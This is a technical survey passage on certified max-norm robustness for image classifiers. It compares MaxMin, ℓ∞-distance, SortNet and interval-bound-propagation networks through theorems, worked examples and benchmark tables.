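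Representing every Boolean function of d inputs takes a depth of order d. Zhang and colleagues show that fractional weights don't help, because any MaxMin network that outputs the correct 0 or 1 at every corner can be replaced by one of the same size with at most one nonzero weight per row, equal to 1 or −1. The replacement is a logic circuit made of NOT and two-input AND and OR gates. With M layers and one output, it has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates.

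For comparison, *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that a ReLU network with no limit on its weights can represent any piecewise linear function of d inputs with a depth of at most log₂(d + 1), rounded up. The order-d requirement matters less for image classification than the log₂ d one, because most Boolean functions look like random labels, which cannot be learned from examples anyway.

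Sorting larger groups reduces the depth needed. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) reports that two-layer networks that sorted all units together easily approximated some toy functions, while networks with pairwise sorting (MaxMin) needed several layers. But networks with large groups are harder to train. In Anil and colleagues' MNIST tests with row limits, sorting whole layers gave a test error of 4.88%, compared with 2.28% for MaxMin. Deep MaxMin networks are also hard to train, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work used no more than four layers.

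### Results on MNIST

Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, row limits and a max-norm Lipschitz constant of 1,000. They trained for a score margin of either 100 or 300, which certifies a radius of 0.05 or 0.15, respectively. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images and under PGD attacks.

| Network | Margin requested | Unperturbed | PGD, radius 0.1 | PGD, radius 0.3 |
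|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no row limits | none | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU | 100 | 93.8% | 10.3% | 0% |
| MaxMin | 100 | 98.1% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| ReLU | 300 | 83.1% | 29.7% | 0% |
| MaxMin | 300 | 94.7% | 75.6% | 22.3% |

For the same requested margin, MaxMin was more accurate than ReLU on unperturbed images and under both attacks, but its certificates were still weak. Zhang and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 79% at a radius of 0.1 and 2% at 0.3, compared with 97.25% and 91.79% for interval bound propagation.

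The 79% is doubtful. Certified accuracy cannot exceed the same network's accuracy under attack, and the better of Anil and colleagues' two MaxMin networks with row limits reached only 75.6% under PGD at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues list 84% under PGD, so their figures may describe a different network. The discrepancy could also come from the certification test in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, which is too lenient. It requires a margin above Kε/2 for a Lipschitz constant K and radius ε, but the correct threshold is 2Kε. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the test uses a threshold of 50 when it should use 200.

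Zhang and colleagues take the 2% as a sign that shallow MaxMin networks cannot represent the required functions. The data allow much larger radii, since Huster and colleagues found that 95% of MNIST images are at a max-norm distance of at least 0.98 from the nearest image of another class.

Huster and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the networks could not represent good solutions. They trained ReLU networks with a penalty on the product of the row-sum norms. Raising the penalty increased the certified radii at first, but further increases only reduced accuracy. Certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and adding units or training longer made little difference. However, deeper networks with this penalty were hard to optimize, so training difficulties may account for part of the weakness.

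### Bounds on several layers at once

The theorems assume that the certificate comes from limiting each layer separately. In the two-input AND example, using the scores' true Lipschitz constant of 1/2 raises the certified radius from 1/4 to 1/2 without changing any weights.

Huster and colleagues obtained a similar gain by bounding two ReLU layers together, using the largest gradient over all on/off patterns. For |x|, this gives the correct constant of 1, while the product of the two layers' row-sum bounds is 2. On MNIST, penalizing the joint bound also gave better certificates than penalizing the product. The joint bound can still be too high. The slope of ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) never exceeds 1, but the joint bound is 2 because it includes the pattern with both ReLUs on, which no x produces.

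*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) trains with a whole-network bound that is provably better than the layer product. The method needs more computation for very deep networks and for many classes, because it bounds the score difference for each pair of classes. Zhang and colleagues expected that their theorems would not apply to such bounds, but left open whether ordinary networks could then achieve good certified robustness with a reasonable amount of computation.

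### The same design in the Euclidean norm

The theorems do not apply to networks whose layers have spectral norm at most 1. With absolute-value activations, these networks can compute the minimum of two inputs without halving it. The rows (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2) have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they form a matrix of spectral norm 1. The network takes absolute values, again with a bias to keep the sum positive, and then applies output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, which also form a vector of length 1. The result is exactly min(x₁, x₂). MaxMin and the absolute value are therefore equally expressive under spectral limits, whereas MaxMin can represent more functions under row limits.

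Repeating the calculation in pairs gives the minimum of all d inputs, so a Euclidean network can certify a radius of 1/2 on the AND data. As with parity, dividing by √d converts this to a max-norm radius, which is 0.018 for 784 inputs. That is 28 times the limit for row-constrained networks with activations on single units. On these data, constraining the layers in the Euclidean norm gives a better max-norm certificate than constraining the row sums directly, even after the √d loss.

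Euclidean networks also have difficulties. Anil and colleagues' universality proof fails for spectral limits, because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can give a matrix of spectral norm √2. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues still described universality for MaxMin networks with spectral limits as an open problem. Depth also matters in practice. Anil and colleagues trained networks with spectral limits to fit a cone-shaped function of 512 inputs, where a perfect fit scores 1. MaxMin scored 0.72 with three layers and 0.88 with seven, ReLU scored 0.46 and 0.49, and sorting whole layers scored 1.00 at both depths.

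Zhang and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing also becomes worse in high dimensions only for ℓp norms with p above 2, and ask why the two methods behave so similarly. Part of the pattern appears when the absolute-value construction is measured in other norms. For p of at least 2, each round of pairwise minimums multiplies the product of the layer constants by 2^(1−2/p). After log₂ d rounds, the total factor is

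d^(1 − 2/p),

which is 1 in the Euclidean norm and d in the max norm. Below p = 2, the construction loses nothing. The limit on smoothing radii shrinks by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is the square root of the construction's loss, so both losses begin at p = 2. But the calculation covers only one way of building the minimum, and it does not explain why adding noise to an input and limiting a network's weights should lead to related exponents.

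## Networks built from max-norm distances

A layer with limits on its row sums must scale signals down before adding them. In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) replaced the addition with units that each compute a max-norm distance, so the network is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm whatever its weights are.

### The ℓ∞-distance neuron

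A conventional unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies an activation. An ℓ∞-distance neuron with weights w and bias b computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

which is the largest absolute difference between any input and its weight, plus a constant. It needs no activation, because the distance is already nonlinear. A small distance means that x resembles w, so the score for each class is the negative of the final layer's output.

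The triangle inequality bounds the difference between the neuron's outputs at x and y by ‖x − y‖∞, as it does for the nearest-example classifier's scores. The max norm of the change in a layer's output is the largest change in any one neuron, so the layer is also 1-Lipschitz in the max norm. Stacking such layers gives a 1-Lipschitz network, so a score margin of m, computed in a single pass through the network, certifies a radius of m/2.

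The gradient shows why the number of inputs d does not matter. Unless two differences tie for the largest, a neuron responds to only one of its inputs, with a slope of 1 or −1. By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score with respect to the image also has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, whose position varies between images. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is therefore 1 for any image size.

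### Why other distances fail

A single neuron that computes a Euclidean distance is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, by the triangle inequality, but a layer of several such neurons need not be. Suppose n of them all have weights of zero, and the input moves directly away from zero by a distance t. Every output rises by t, so the output vector moves by √n·t. With ℓ1 distances and the ℓ1 norm, it moves by n·t.

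With a general ℓp norm, a layer of n distance neurons can stretch a change in its input by a factor of up to n^(1/p), which equals 1 only in the max norm. For 5,120 Euclidean neurons the factor is about 72, and the next layer can stretch the change again. Dividing each layer's outputs by this factor would restore a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it would also shrink the margins, as row limits do.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this rules out a guarantee for AdderNet, an earlier network that looks similar. AdderNet uses ℓ1 distances to replace multiplications with additions, which take less computation.

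### A network with three inputs

An example classifier has three inputs, two hidden neurons and two output neurons, all with zero bias. The hidden neurons have weights (0, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0.5). The output neurons have weights (0, 1) for class A and (1, 0) for class B.

The input x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) differs from the first hidden neuron's weights by 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so that neuron outputs 0.2. It differs from the second neuron's weights by 0.8, 0.9 and 0, so that neuron outputs 0.9. The vector (0.2, 0.9) is at a max-norm distance of 0.2 from class A's weights and 0.9 from class B's. The scores are therefore −0.2 and −0.9, the margin is 0.7, and the certified radius is 0.35.

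| Perturbation | Hidden outputs | Score A | Score B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.9 | A |
| (0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | 0.5, 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | A |
| (0.35, −0.35, 0) | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | Tie |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0) | 0.6, 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | B |

The perturbation of size 0.3 moves both hidden outputs and both scores by exactly 0.3, the most that a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows. The change to the third input has no effect because both hidden neurons have a larger difference at another input. The scores tie at a perturbation of 0.35, so the certificate is exact in this case.

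### Computing a maximum and other logical functions

If every weight is −c and the bias is also −c, the neuron computes

maxᵢ |xᵢ + c| − c = maxᵢ xᵢ,

provided that c is large enough to keep every xᵢ + c from going negative. Weights of +c give −minᵢ xᵢ instead. If c is large, giving an input a weight of zero makes the neuron ignore it, so one neuron can take the maximum of any chosen inputs, with any chosen signs.

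Networks built from max-norm distances can compute logical AND with a certified radius of 1/2 for any number of inputs d, whereas the radius for row-constrained networks is at most 1/(2d). One hidden neuron computes −minᵢ xᵢ, and two output neurons convert it into scores of minᵢ xᵢ for label 1 and 1 − minᵢ xᵢ for label 0. The margin is 1 at every example, which gives the radius of 1/2.

In their later paper on Boolean functions, Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers can represent every Boolean function exactly. They write the function as an OR of ANDs. An AND fails when any of its conditions fails, so a hidden neuron can test an AND by taking the maximum of the negated conditions, which is 0 only if the AND holds. The output neuron then checks whether any hidden output is 0.

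A network of max-norm distance neurons can compute the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two hidden neurons have weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the output neuron has weights (2, 2), and every bias is −1. The hidden outputs are then max(1 − x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, 1 − x₂). For the input (1, 0), the hidden outputs are 0 and 1, and the final output is 1. For (1, 1), both hidden outputs are 1, and the final output is 0.

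Two layers are enough, but they may have to be extremely wide. Parity of d inputs requires 2^(d−1) ANDs, and this construction uses one hidden neuron for each AND. The theorem also covers order statistics, since the k-th largest input is the largest of the minimums of all possible groups of k inputs. The number of groups also grows very quickly.

The theorem changed the explanation for why distance networks outperform GroupSort networks on MNIST. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was GroupSort's projection step, which is slow and makes training harder. The Boolean results suggest that the cause is instead the shallow depth of the MaxMin networks.

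### The maximum of many pyramids

Zhang and colleagues also prove that distance networks of width d + 2 can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm on a bounded set. Their proof takes a maximum of 1-Lipschitz functions, which is always 1-Lipschitz. Standard proofs for ReLU networks instead add up many small bumps, but a sum of 1-Lipschitz functions need not be 1-Lipschitz.

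To approximate g to within ε, choose a grid fine enough that every input lies within ε/2 of some grid point z. At each grid point, place a pyramid

g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞,

which has height g(z) at its peak and falls away with slope 1. No pyramid rises above g, because g cannot fall faster than the pyramid does. At any input x, the pyramid from a grid point within ε/2 has dropped by at most ε/2 from its peak, and g(x) is at most ε/2 above that peak. The maximum of all the pyramids is therefore never more than ε below g.

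The network computes this maximum over successive layers. In each layer, d neurons copy the input, one helps compute the current pyramid, and one stores the highest value so far. A pyramid depends on the largest of the 2d terms xⱼ − zⱼ and zⱼ − xⱼ, which the network compares one at a time.

### What the theorems leave open

The pyramid network is far too large to build. On the unit cube, achieving an error of 0.1 takes about 10^d grid points, which is 10^3,072 for CIFAR-10. Each pyramid also needs thousands of layers.

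*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network with only two layers can fit a dataset by reproducing the nearest-example classifier on the training set. Each hidden neuron uses one training image as its weights, so it outputs the distance to that image. Each output neuron uses a large weight C for the images of its own class, a weight of zero for the others and a bias of −C, so it outputs minus the smallest distance to its class. The network therefore matches that classifier's certified radius at every training image, and on CIFAR-10 this radius is well above 8/255.

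For CIFAR-10, the construction has 50,000 hidden neurons and about 154 million weights. The trained six-layer distance network has about 121 million weights, so size alone does not explain why trained networks fall short of perfect certified accuracy on the training set. However, the nearest-example classifier can still misclassify new images, and gradient descent may not find it.

Zhang and colleagues did bound the error on new examples under attack, for two classes. The bound is the share of training examples whose margins are too small, plus a term of order

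LW²/(δ√n),

where L is the number of layers, W is the width, n is the number of training examples and δ, which is at most 1, is the extra margin demanded. They describe the bound as independent of the input dimension. However, the theorem requires W to be at least d, so this term grows at least as fast as d². For a six-layer network of width 5,120 and 50,000 examples it is about 700,000 before constants and logarithmic factors, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

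### Training with sparse gradients

The max-norm distance that makes distance neurons robust also makes them hard to train. For a given image, only the weight that differs most from its input affects a neuron's output, so all the neuron's other weights have a gradient of zero. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network directly from random weights, less than 1% of the weights changed during an epoch (one pass through the training images).

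Training therefore started with ℓp distances, which give every weight a gradient. The size of that gradient is proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of the difference between the weight and its input. At p = 8, a weight whose difference is 80% of the largest one gets a gradient 21% as large. As p grows, this ratio shrinks towards zero and the neuron approaches the max-norm version. On CIFAR-10, training used p = 8 for 100 epochs, raised p exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, and used true max-norm distances for the last 50.

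Three other changes adapt standard methods to distance neurons:

- *Mean-shift normalization.* Distances are never negative, so outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. Batch normalization would subtract each neuron's average output and divide by its standard deviation, but the division changes the Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues only subtract the average. After training, that average is a fixed number and acts as a bias.
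- *Identity initialization.* In layers with as many outputs as inputs, they set one weight in each neuron to −10, using a different input for each neuron. That input's difference is then the largest, so the neuron passes the input on with a constant added, and the layer starts out as a copy of the one before. With ordinary random weights, training accuracy fell from 63.8% with seven layers to 58.7% with ten. With identity initialization, it rose from 66.6% to 68.8%.
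- *ℓp weight decay.* Ordinary weight decay penalizes the Euclidean norm of the weights, which does not control the size of a max-norm distance. They penalize the ℓp norm with the current value of p, so as p grows the penalty acts almost entirely on the largest weights.

### Adding conventional layers on top

Certification does not require a network to be 1-Lipschitz everywhere, because only its behaviour near real images matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a combined model, in which a distance network feeds a small conventional network with one hidden layer of 512 tanh units.

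Certifying this model at radius ε relies on the fact that changing the input by at most ε changes each output of the distance network by at most ε. The conventional part therefore receives values within ε of the original ones, and interval bound propagation carries these ranges through its layers. For example, a linear unit with weights (2, −1) turns ranges of ±ε into a range of ±3ε. The tanh function is increasing, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

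For the last layer, the method bounds the difference between two scores directly. If the scores have weights (2, 1) and (2, 0), and each input to the layer can change by at most ε, bounding them separately gives ranges of ±3ε and ±2ε, which would allow their difference to change by 5ε. But the difference has weights (0, 1), so it can change by at most ε. The prediction has a certificate if these bounds on the differences keep the correct class's score above every other score.

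Each linear layer widens the ranges by a row sum. Row sums also make layer products loose, but here only two layers contribute. Training the conventional part also requires the interval bounds, so the combined model loses some of the simplicity of a margin certificate.

### The first results

Zhang and colleagues used fully connected networks with 5,120 neurons in each hidden distance layer. The distance network alone had five layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. The best earlier method in their comparison combined interval bounds with linear relaxations.

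| Dataset and radius | Model | Unperturbed | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Distance network | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Combined model | 50.80% | 37.06% | 35.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best earlier method | 46.29% | 35.69% | 33.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Distance network | 98.54% | 94.71% | 92.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Combined model | 98.56% | 95.28% | 93.09% |
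| MNIST, 0.3 | Best earlier method | 98.18% | 93.95% | 92.98% |

On CIFAR-10, the distance network alone only matched the earlier method's certified accuracy, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was about ten percentage points higher. An epoch took 20 seconds, compared with 43 for the earlier method. A convolutional version of the combined model reached 34.30% certified accuracy, slightly less than the fully connected version, and needed more than four times the computation.

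The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as Zhang and colleagues added their training methods. They did not test mean-shift normalization separately.

| Training | Distance network | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the methods below | 7.02% | 27.76% |
| ℓp distances first | 32.56% | 29.71% |
| Also identity initialization | 32.71% | 35.02% |
| Also ordinary weight decay | 29.01% | 32.49% |
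| ℓp weight decay instead | 33.30% | 35.42% |

Starting training with ℓp distances accounts for nearly all the improvement in the distance network, while identity initialization matters most for the combined model. Ordinary weight decay makes both worse, as the mismatch of norms would suggest. Even the best distance network classified only 65.5% of its training images correctly. Since a network of similar size could certify every training image, the low accuracy was probably due to the training.

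### Why hinge loss failed

Zhang and colleagues trained the distance network with hinge loss, which penalizes an image by θ − m if its margin m is below a threshold θ. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin just above 16/255, but they needed θ = 80/255 to get good results. In the follow-up, they found that only 1.62% of training images ended up with a margin above θ. Even after 4,000 epochs of training, the share was below 2.5%.

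For all the other images, the loss is θ − m, so training increases the average margin regardless of the radius. The loss has the same slope at a margin of 60/255 as at 10/255, although an image with the larger margin already has a large enough certificate. Lowering θ should have fixed this, but thresholds below about 48/255 reduced certified accuracy even on the training images.

They traced the problem to the ℓp distances. In the max norm, a layer of ℓp neurons with n inputs has a Lipschitz constant of up to n^(1/p), and these factors multiply across layers. At p = 8, the bound for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network is 568. An attack on trained networks with p set back to 8 changed the outputs by an average of about 120 times the perturbation, so the bound is large partly because the networks really are sensitive.

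With a constant of 568, a margin of 80/255 certifies a radius of 0.07/255. An image can therefore pass the threshold and stop contributing to the loss early in training, while still very close to the decision boundary. As p rises, the constant falls towards 1 and the margins fall with it. By then the gradients are too sparse for training to repair the network.

### Mixing two losses

The follow-up kept the architecture and changed the loss to

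λ · (cross-entropy of the scores times s) + min(max(1 − m/θ, 0), 1).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, always decreases as the margin grows, so it has no threshold that an image can pass too early. A conventional network can enlarge its scores to reduce this loss, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so training also fits the scale s. Removing s afterwards does not change any prediction.

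The second term is a clipped hinge loss. It falls from 1 to 0 as the margin m rises from 0 to θ, and stays at 1 for misclassified images, where m is negative. It therefore provides a gradient only for images that the network already classifies correctly. Late in training, when gradients are sparse, misclassified images have little chance of becoming robust.

The weight λ falls from 0.1 to nearly zero as p rises from 8 to 1,000, and is zero once the network uses true max-norm distances. Cross-entropy therefore has the most influence while the Lipschitz constant is large, and the clipped hinge loss has more influence when margins translate into certificates. The table compares losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each with its best settings.

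| Loss | Unperturbed | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with a required margin | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Mixed, fixed λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Mixed, falling λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Neither original loss does well alone, and most of the gain comes from combining them. Decreasing λ during training adds less than a percentage point, but it makes the result much less sensitive to the choice of λ. Longer training explains little of the improvement, since the best network trained for 1,300 epochs, but training for the original 800 still gave a certified accuracy of 39.61%.

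Under PGD, the best network's accuracy was 41.84%. Its true robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore lies between 40.06% and 41.84%, so a better certificate could raise the certified accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

### Large and small radii

The new loss helped more at larger radii, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that hinge loss trains distance networks especially poorly there. The table gives certified accuracy for distance networks without conventional layers and the best conventional network in the follow-up's comparison.

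| Dataset and radius | Hinge loss | Mixed loss | Best conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.64% | 93.20% | 93.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.94% | 54.12% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.30% | 40.06% | 34.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 19.28% | 29.04% | 24.48% |

At 2/255, the distance network classified only 60.61% of unperturbed images correctly, and certified accuracy cannot exceed that. The conventional network, trained with COLT, classified 78.4% correctly, but certifying it on the test set took days on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues expect better architectures to help, since their networks are fully connected and do not use the layout of an image.

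They also give a theoretical reason to prefer distance networks to conventional ones certified by interval bounds. Mirman and colleagues had proved that, for a certain dataset of three points, no conventional network allows interval bounds to certify the largest possible radius at every point. For the same dataset, the margins of a two-layer distance network are enough to do so.

The theorem establishes an advantage over one way of certifying conventional networks, at the largest possible radius. The CIFAR-10 benchmarks use much smaller radii, so the theorem does not explain the five-point lead at 8/255. COLT, which uses a more precise certificate, is ahead at 2/255.

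### Many classes

The results are weakest on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a radius of 1/255, the combined model from 2021 certified 16.31% of test images and classified 21.82% of unperturbed ones correctly. The best conventional network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison certified slightly fewer, 15.86%, but classified 27.86% of unperturbed images correctly. It needed 33 times as much computation.

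The number of classes may not be the only cause, because TinyImageNet also has larger images and fewer training examples per class than CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues reported no TinyImageNet result for a distance network alone. They tested the mixed loss only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. Its gain of almost seven points on CIFAR-10 therefore may not carry over to a dataset with hundreds of classes.

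## Networks built from sorted inputs, and how max-norm designs now compare

A distance neuron responds only to the input that differs most from its weight. In their paper on Boolean functions, Zhang and colleagues generalized it to a neuron that sorts the differences by size and can give weight to all of them, and they called the resulting network SortNet. Ordinary networks trained for certification have since overtaken SortNet at small radii, but not at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

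### The sorting neuron

A SortNet neuron adds a bias bᵢ to each input xᵢ and applies an activation σ, which gives zᵢ = σ(xᵢ + bᵢ). It sorts these n values from largest to smallest and outputs

w₁·z₍₁₎ + w₂·z₍₂₎ + … + w_n·z₍n₎, with |w₁| + … + |w_n| ≤ 1,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th largest value.

If σ is 1-Lipschitz, the neuron is also 1-Lipschitz in the max norm. Suppose each input changes by at most ε. The biases are constants, so each zᵢ also changes by at most ε. Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, so the same bound holds for each sorted value. The output therefore changes by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|), which is at most ε.

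A sorting neuron's weights have the same limit as a row in a row-constrained network, but they apply to ranks instead of particular inputs. A row-constrained unit that responds to all d inputs has to divide its weight among them, so it handles logical AND badly. A sorting neuron can put a weight of 1 on the last rank and output the minimum exactly.

Distance networks are a special case. A distance neuron with weights wᵢ outputs the largest |xᵢ − wᵢ|. A neuron with sorted inputs gives the same output when its activation is the absolute value, its biases are −wᵢ, and all its weight is on the first rank.

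GroupSort networks are another special case, because large offsets can keep the groups apart when a neuron sorts all the values together. For example, with the groups (3, 5) and (1, 4), subtracting 10 from the second group gives 3, 5, −9 and −6, which sort to 5, 3, −6 and −9. Adding 10 back to the last two gives 5, 3, 4 and 1, with each group sorted separately. The biases supply the offsets, and the next layer can absorb the constant correction.

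SortNet is also more flexible than GroupSort. GroupSort passes the same sorted values to every neuron in the next layer. Each SortNet neuron has its own biases, so it can move a chosen input to the top or bottom of its sorted order without affecting other neurons.

### Training without sorting

This flexibility is expensive. In a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 neurons, each neuron has its own order, so every image would need 5,120 separate sorts. Zhang and colleagues avoided them by fixing the weights to

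wₖ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1),

where ρ is at least 0 and below 1. For ρ = 0.3, the first three weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063.

With these weights, the neuron's output equals the average result of a simple random procedure. Set each zᵢ to zero with probability ρ, independently of the others, and take the maximum of what remains. The k-th largest value is the maximum if it survives and all k − 1 larger values do not, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). That is exactly its weight in the sum. For the numbers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the possibilities are:

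| Outcome | Probability | Maximum | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 survives | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 drops out, 0.6 survives | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.126 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 drop out, 0.2 survives | 0.063 | 0.2 | 0.0126 |
| All three drop out | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.7686, which equals 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.21 · 0.6 + 0.063 · 0.2. The values must not be negative, since a zero from a dropped input would exceed any negative value. The absolute-value activation keeps them nonnegative.

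During training, each neuron therefore computes a single random maximum instead of a sorted sum. At each step, the network is a distance network with a share ρ of its hidden neurons missing, much as in dropout. A layer between two thinned layers needs (1 − ρ)² of the usual computation, or 49% for ρ = 0.3.

The random maximum has the right average for one neuron with fixed inputs. With several layers, the averages no longer match exactly, because the next layer applies an absolute value and a maximum to random inputs, and the average of a maximum generally differs from the maximum of the averages.

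At test time the sum has to be exact, but the weights shrink so quickly that Zhang and colleagues used only the ten largest values. For ρ = 0.3, this changes a neuron's output by at most 0.000006 times the largest of those values. Dropping the rest doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the remaining weights still total less than 1.

### SortNet's results

Zhang and colleagues kept the layer sizes of the earlier distance networks and the gradual change from ℓp to max-norm distances, and used a similar mixture of losses. The combined design, with conventional layers on top, gave the best result on every benchmark below except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives their best certified result and the median of eight runs for each benchmark. Times are for one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

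| Dataset and radius | Unperturbed | PGD | Certified, best run | Certified, median | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% | 56.47% | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% | 40.08% | 14.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% | 17.64% | 156 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% | 9.41% | 2,192 |

SortNet's improvement over distance networks depends on the radius. At 2/255, its median is more than two percentage points above the best distance network's 54.12%. At 8/255, its median of 40.08% is practically the same as the distance network's 40.06%, though SortNet achieved this without the special initialization and weight decay.

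The mixed loss helped distance networks a great deal on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues searched over its settings and reached a certified accuracy of only 11.04%. They suspect that the large number of classes is the cause.

They also varied ρ on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed. Values around 0.3 usually worked best, often by more than five points over ρ = 0, which uses only the maximum. They attribute the improvement to the extra order statistics. But raising ρ increases the share of neurons that drop out during training, which may reduce overfitting on its own. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

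On the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, the best earlier result in the comparison was 8.73%. The smaller of the two SortNets reached 9.02% and took 12 minutes per epoch instead of four and a half hours.

### Interval bound propagation

That earlier result came from an ordinary network trained with a version of interval bound propagation (IBP), the main rival to max-norm Lipschitz designs. IBP starts with the range [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε] for each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with the network

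y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2. The calculation therefore proves that y is never negative.

These ranges can be too wide because IBP doesn't account for how units depend on each other. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so IBP gives h₁ − h₂ a range of −4 to 4. But h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, which stays between −2 and 2.

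Each linear layer widens the ranges by a row sum, so their width can grow as fast as the product of row sums. IBP gives narrower ranges than the product implies when a ReLU is off for its whole range, because the unit then outputs zero and adds no width. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for certification have sparser activations, so training seems to make use of this effect.

In its original form, IBP training minimizes the loss for the worst scores that the ranges allow. This keeps the ranges narrow but costs a lot of accuracy. Newer methods relax the pressure:

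- SABR first looks for a damaging perturbation with an attack, then propagates a smaller box around it instead of the full range.
- MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

Both training losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. After training, a separate verifier has to certify each image. It combines linear bounds on the ReLUs with a search that splits uncertain ReLUs into on and off cases.

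### Certified training after SortNet

Mao and colleagues retrained the main IBP-based methods with the same seven-layer convolutional network, the same verifier and carefully tuned settings. Most improved on their published results, and the newer methods lost much of their advantage over the older ones. The next table gives unperturbed accuracy followed by certified accuracy. SortNet's figures are again from its best runs.

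| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / **40.39%** | 25.69% / 18.18% |
| Plain IBP, retuned | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.82% / **64.41%** | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / **27.73%** |

SortNet is five points ahead at 8/255 and more than seven points behind on the other two benchmarks. Even plain IBP now comes within a point of SortNet at 2/255 and beats it on TinyImageNet. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared SortNet with an IBP network that certified 52.85% at 2/255. About three points of SortNet's lead over IBP came from using this baseline, which tuning and a stronger verifier could improve. SortNet might also gain from more tuning, since Zhang and colleagues did not adjust ρ on TinyImageNet.

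A better verifier would not close the gap on TinyImageNet. SortNet's accuracy there under PGD is 21.57%, and no certificate can exceed that.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that SortNet falls behind MTL-IBP at 2/255 because it is less accurate on unperturbed images. At that radius, it classifies far fewer images correctly, but it certifies 84% of those, slightly more than MTL-IBP's 82%. At 8/255, the two are about equally accurate on unperturbed images, and SortNet certifies 74% of its correct predictions, compared with 65% for MTL-IBP.

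With the same seven-layer network, the best adversarially trained model in *CTBENCH* kept 42.48% accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255, only two points above SortNet's certified accuracy. It was much more accurate on unperturbed images, at 78.95%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

SortNet is also faster to certify, taking eight seconds for the CIFAR-10 test set. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports a total verification time of 208 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reduced from 1,311 hours.

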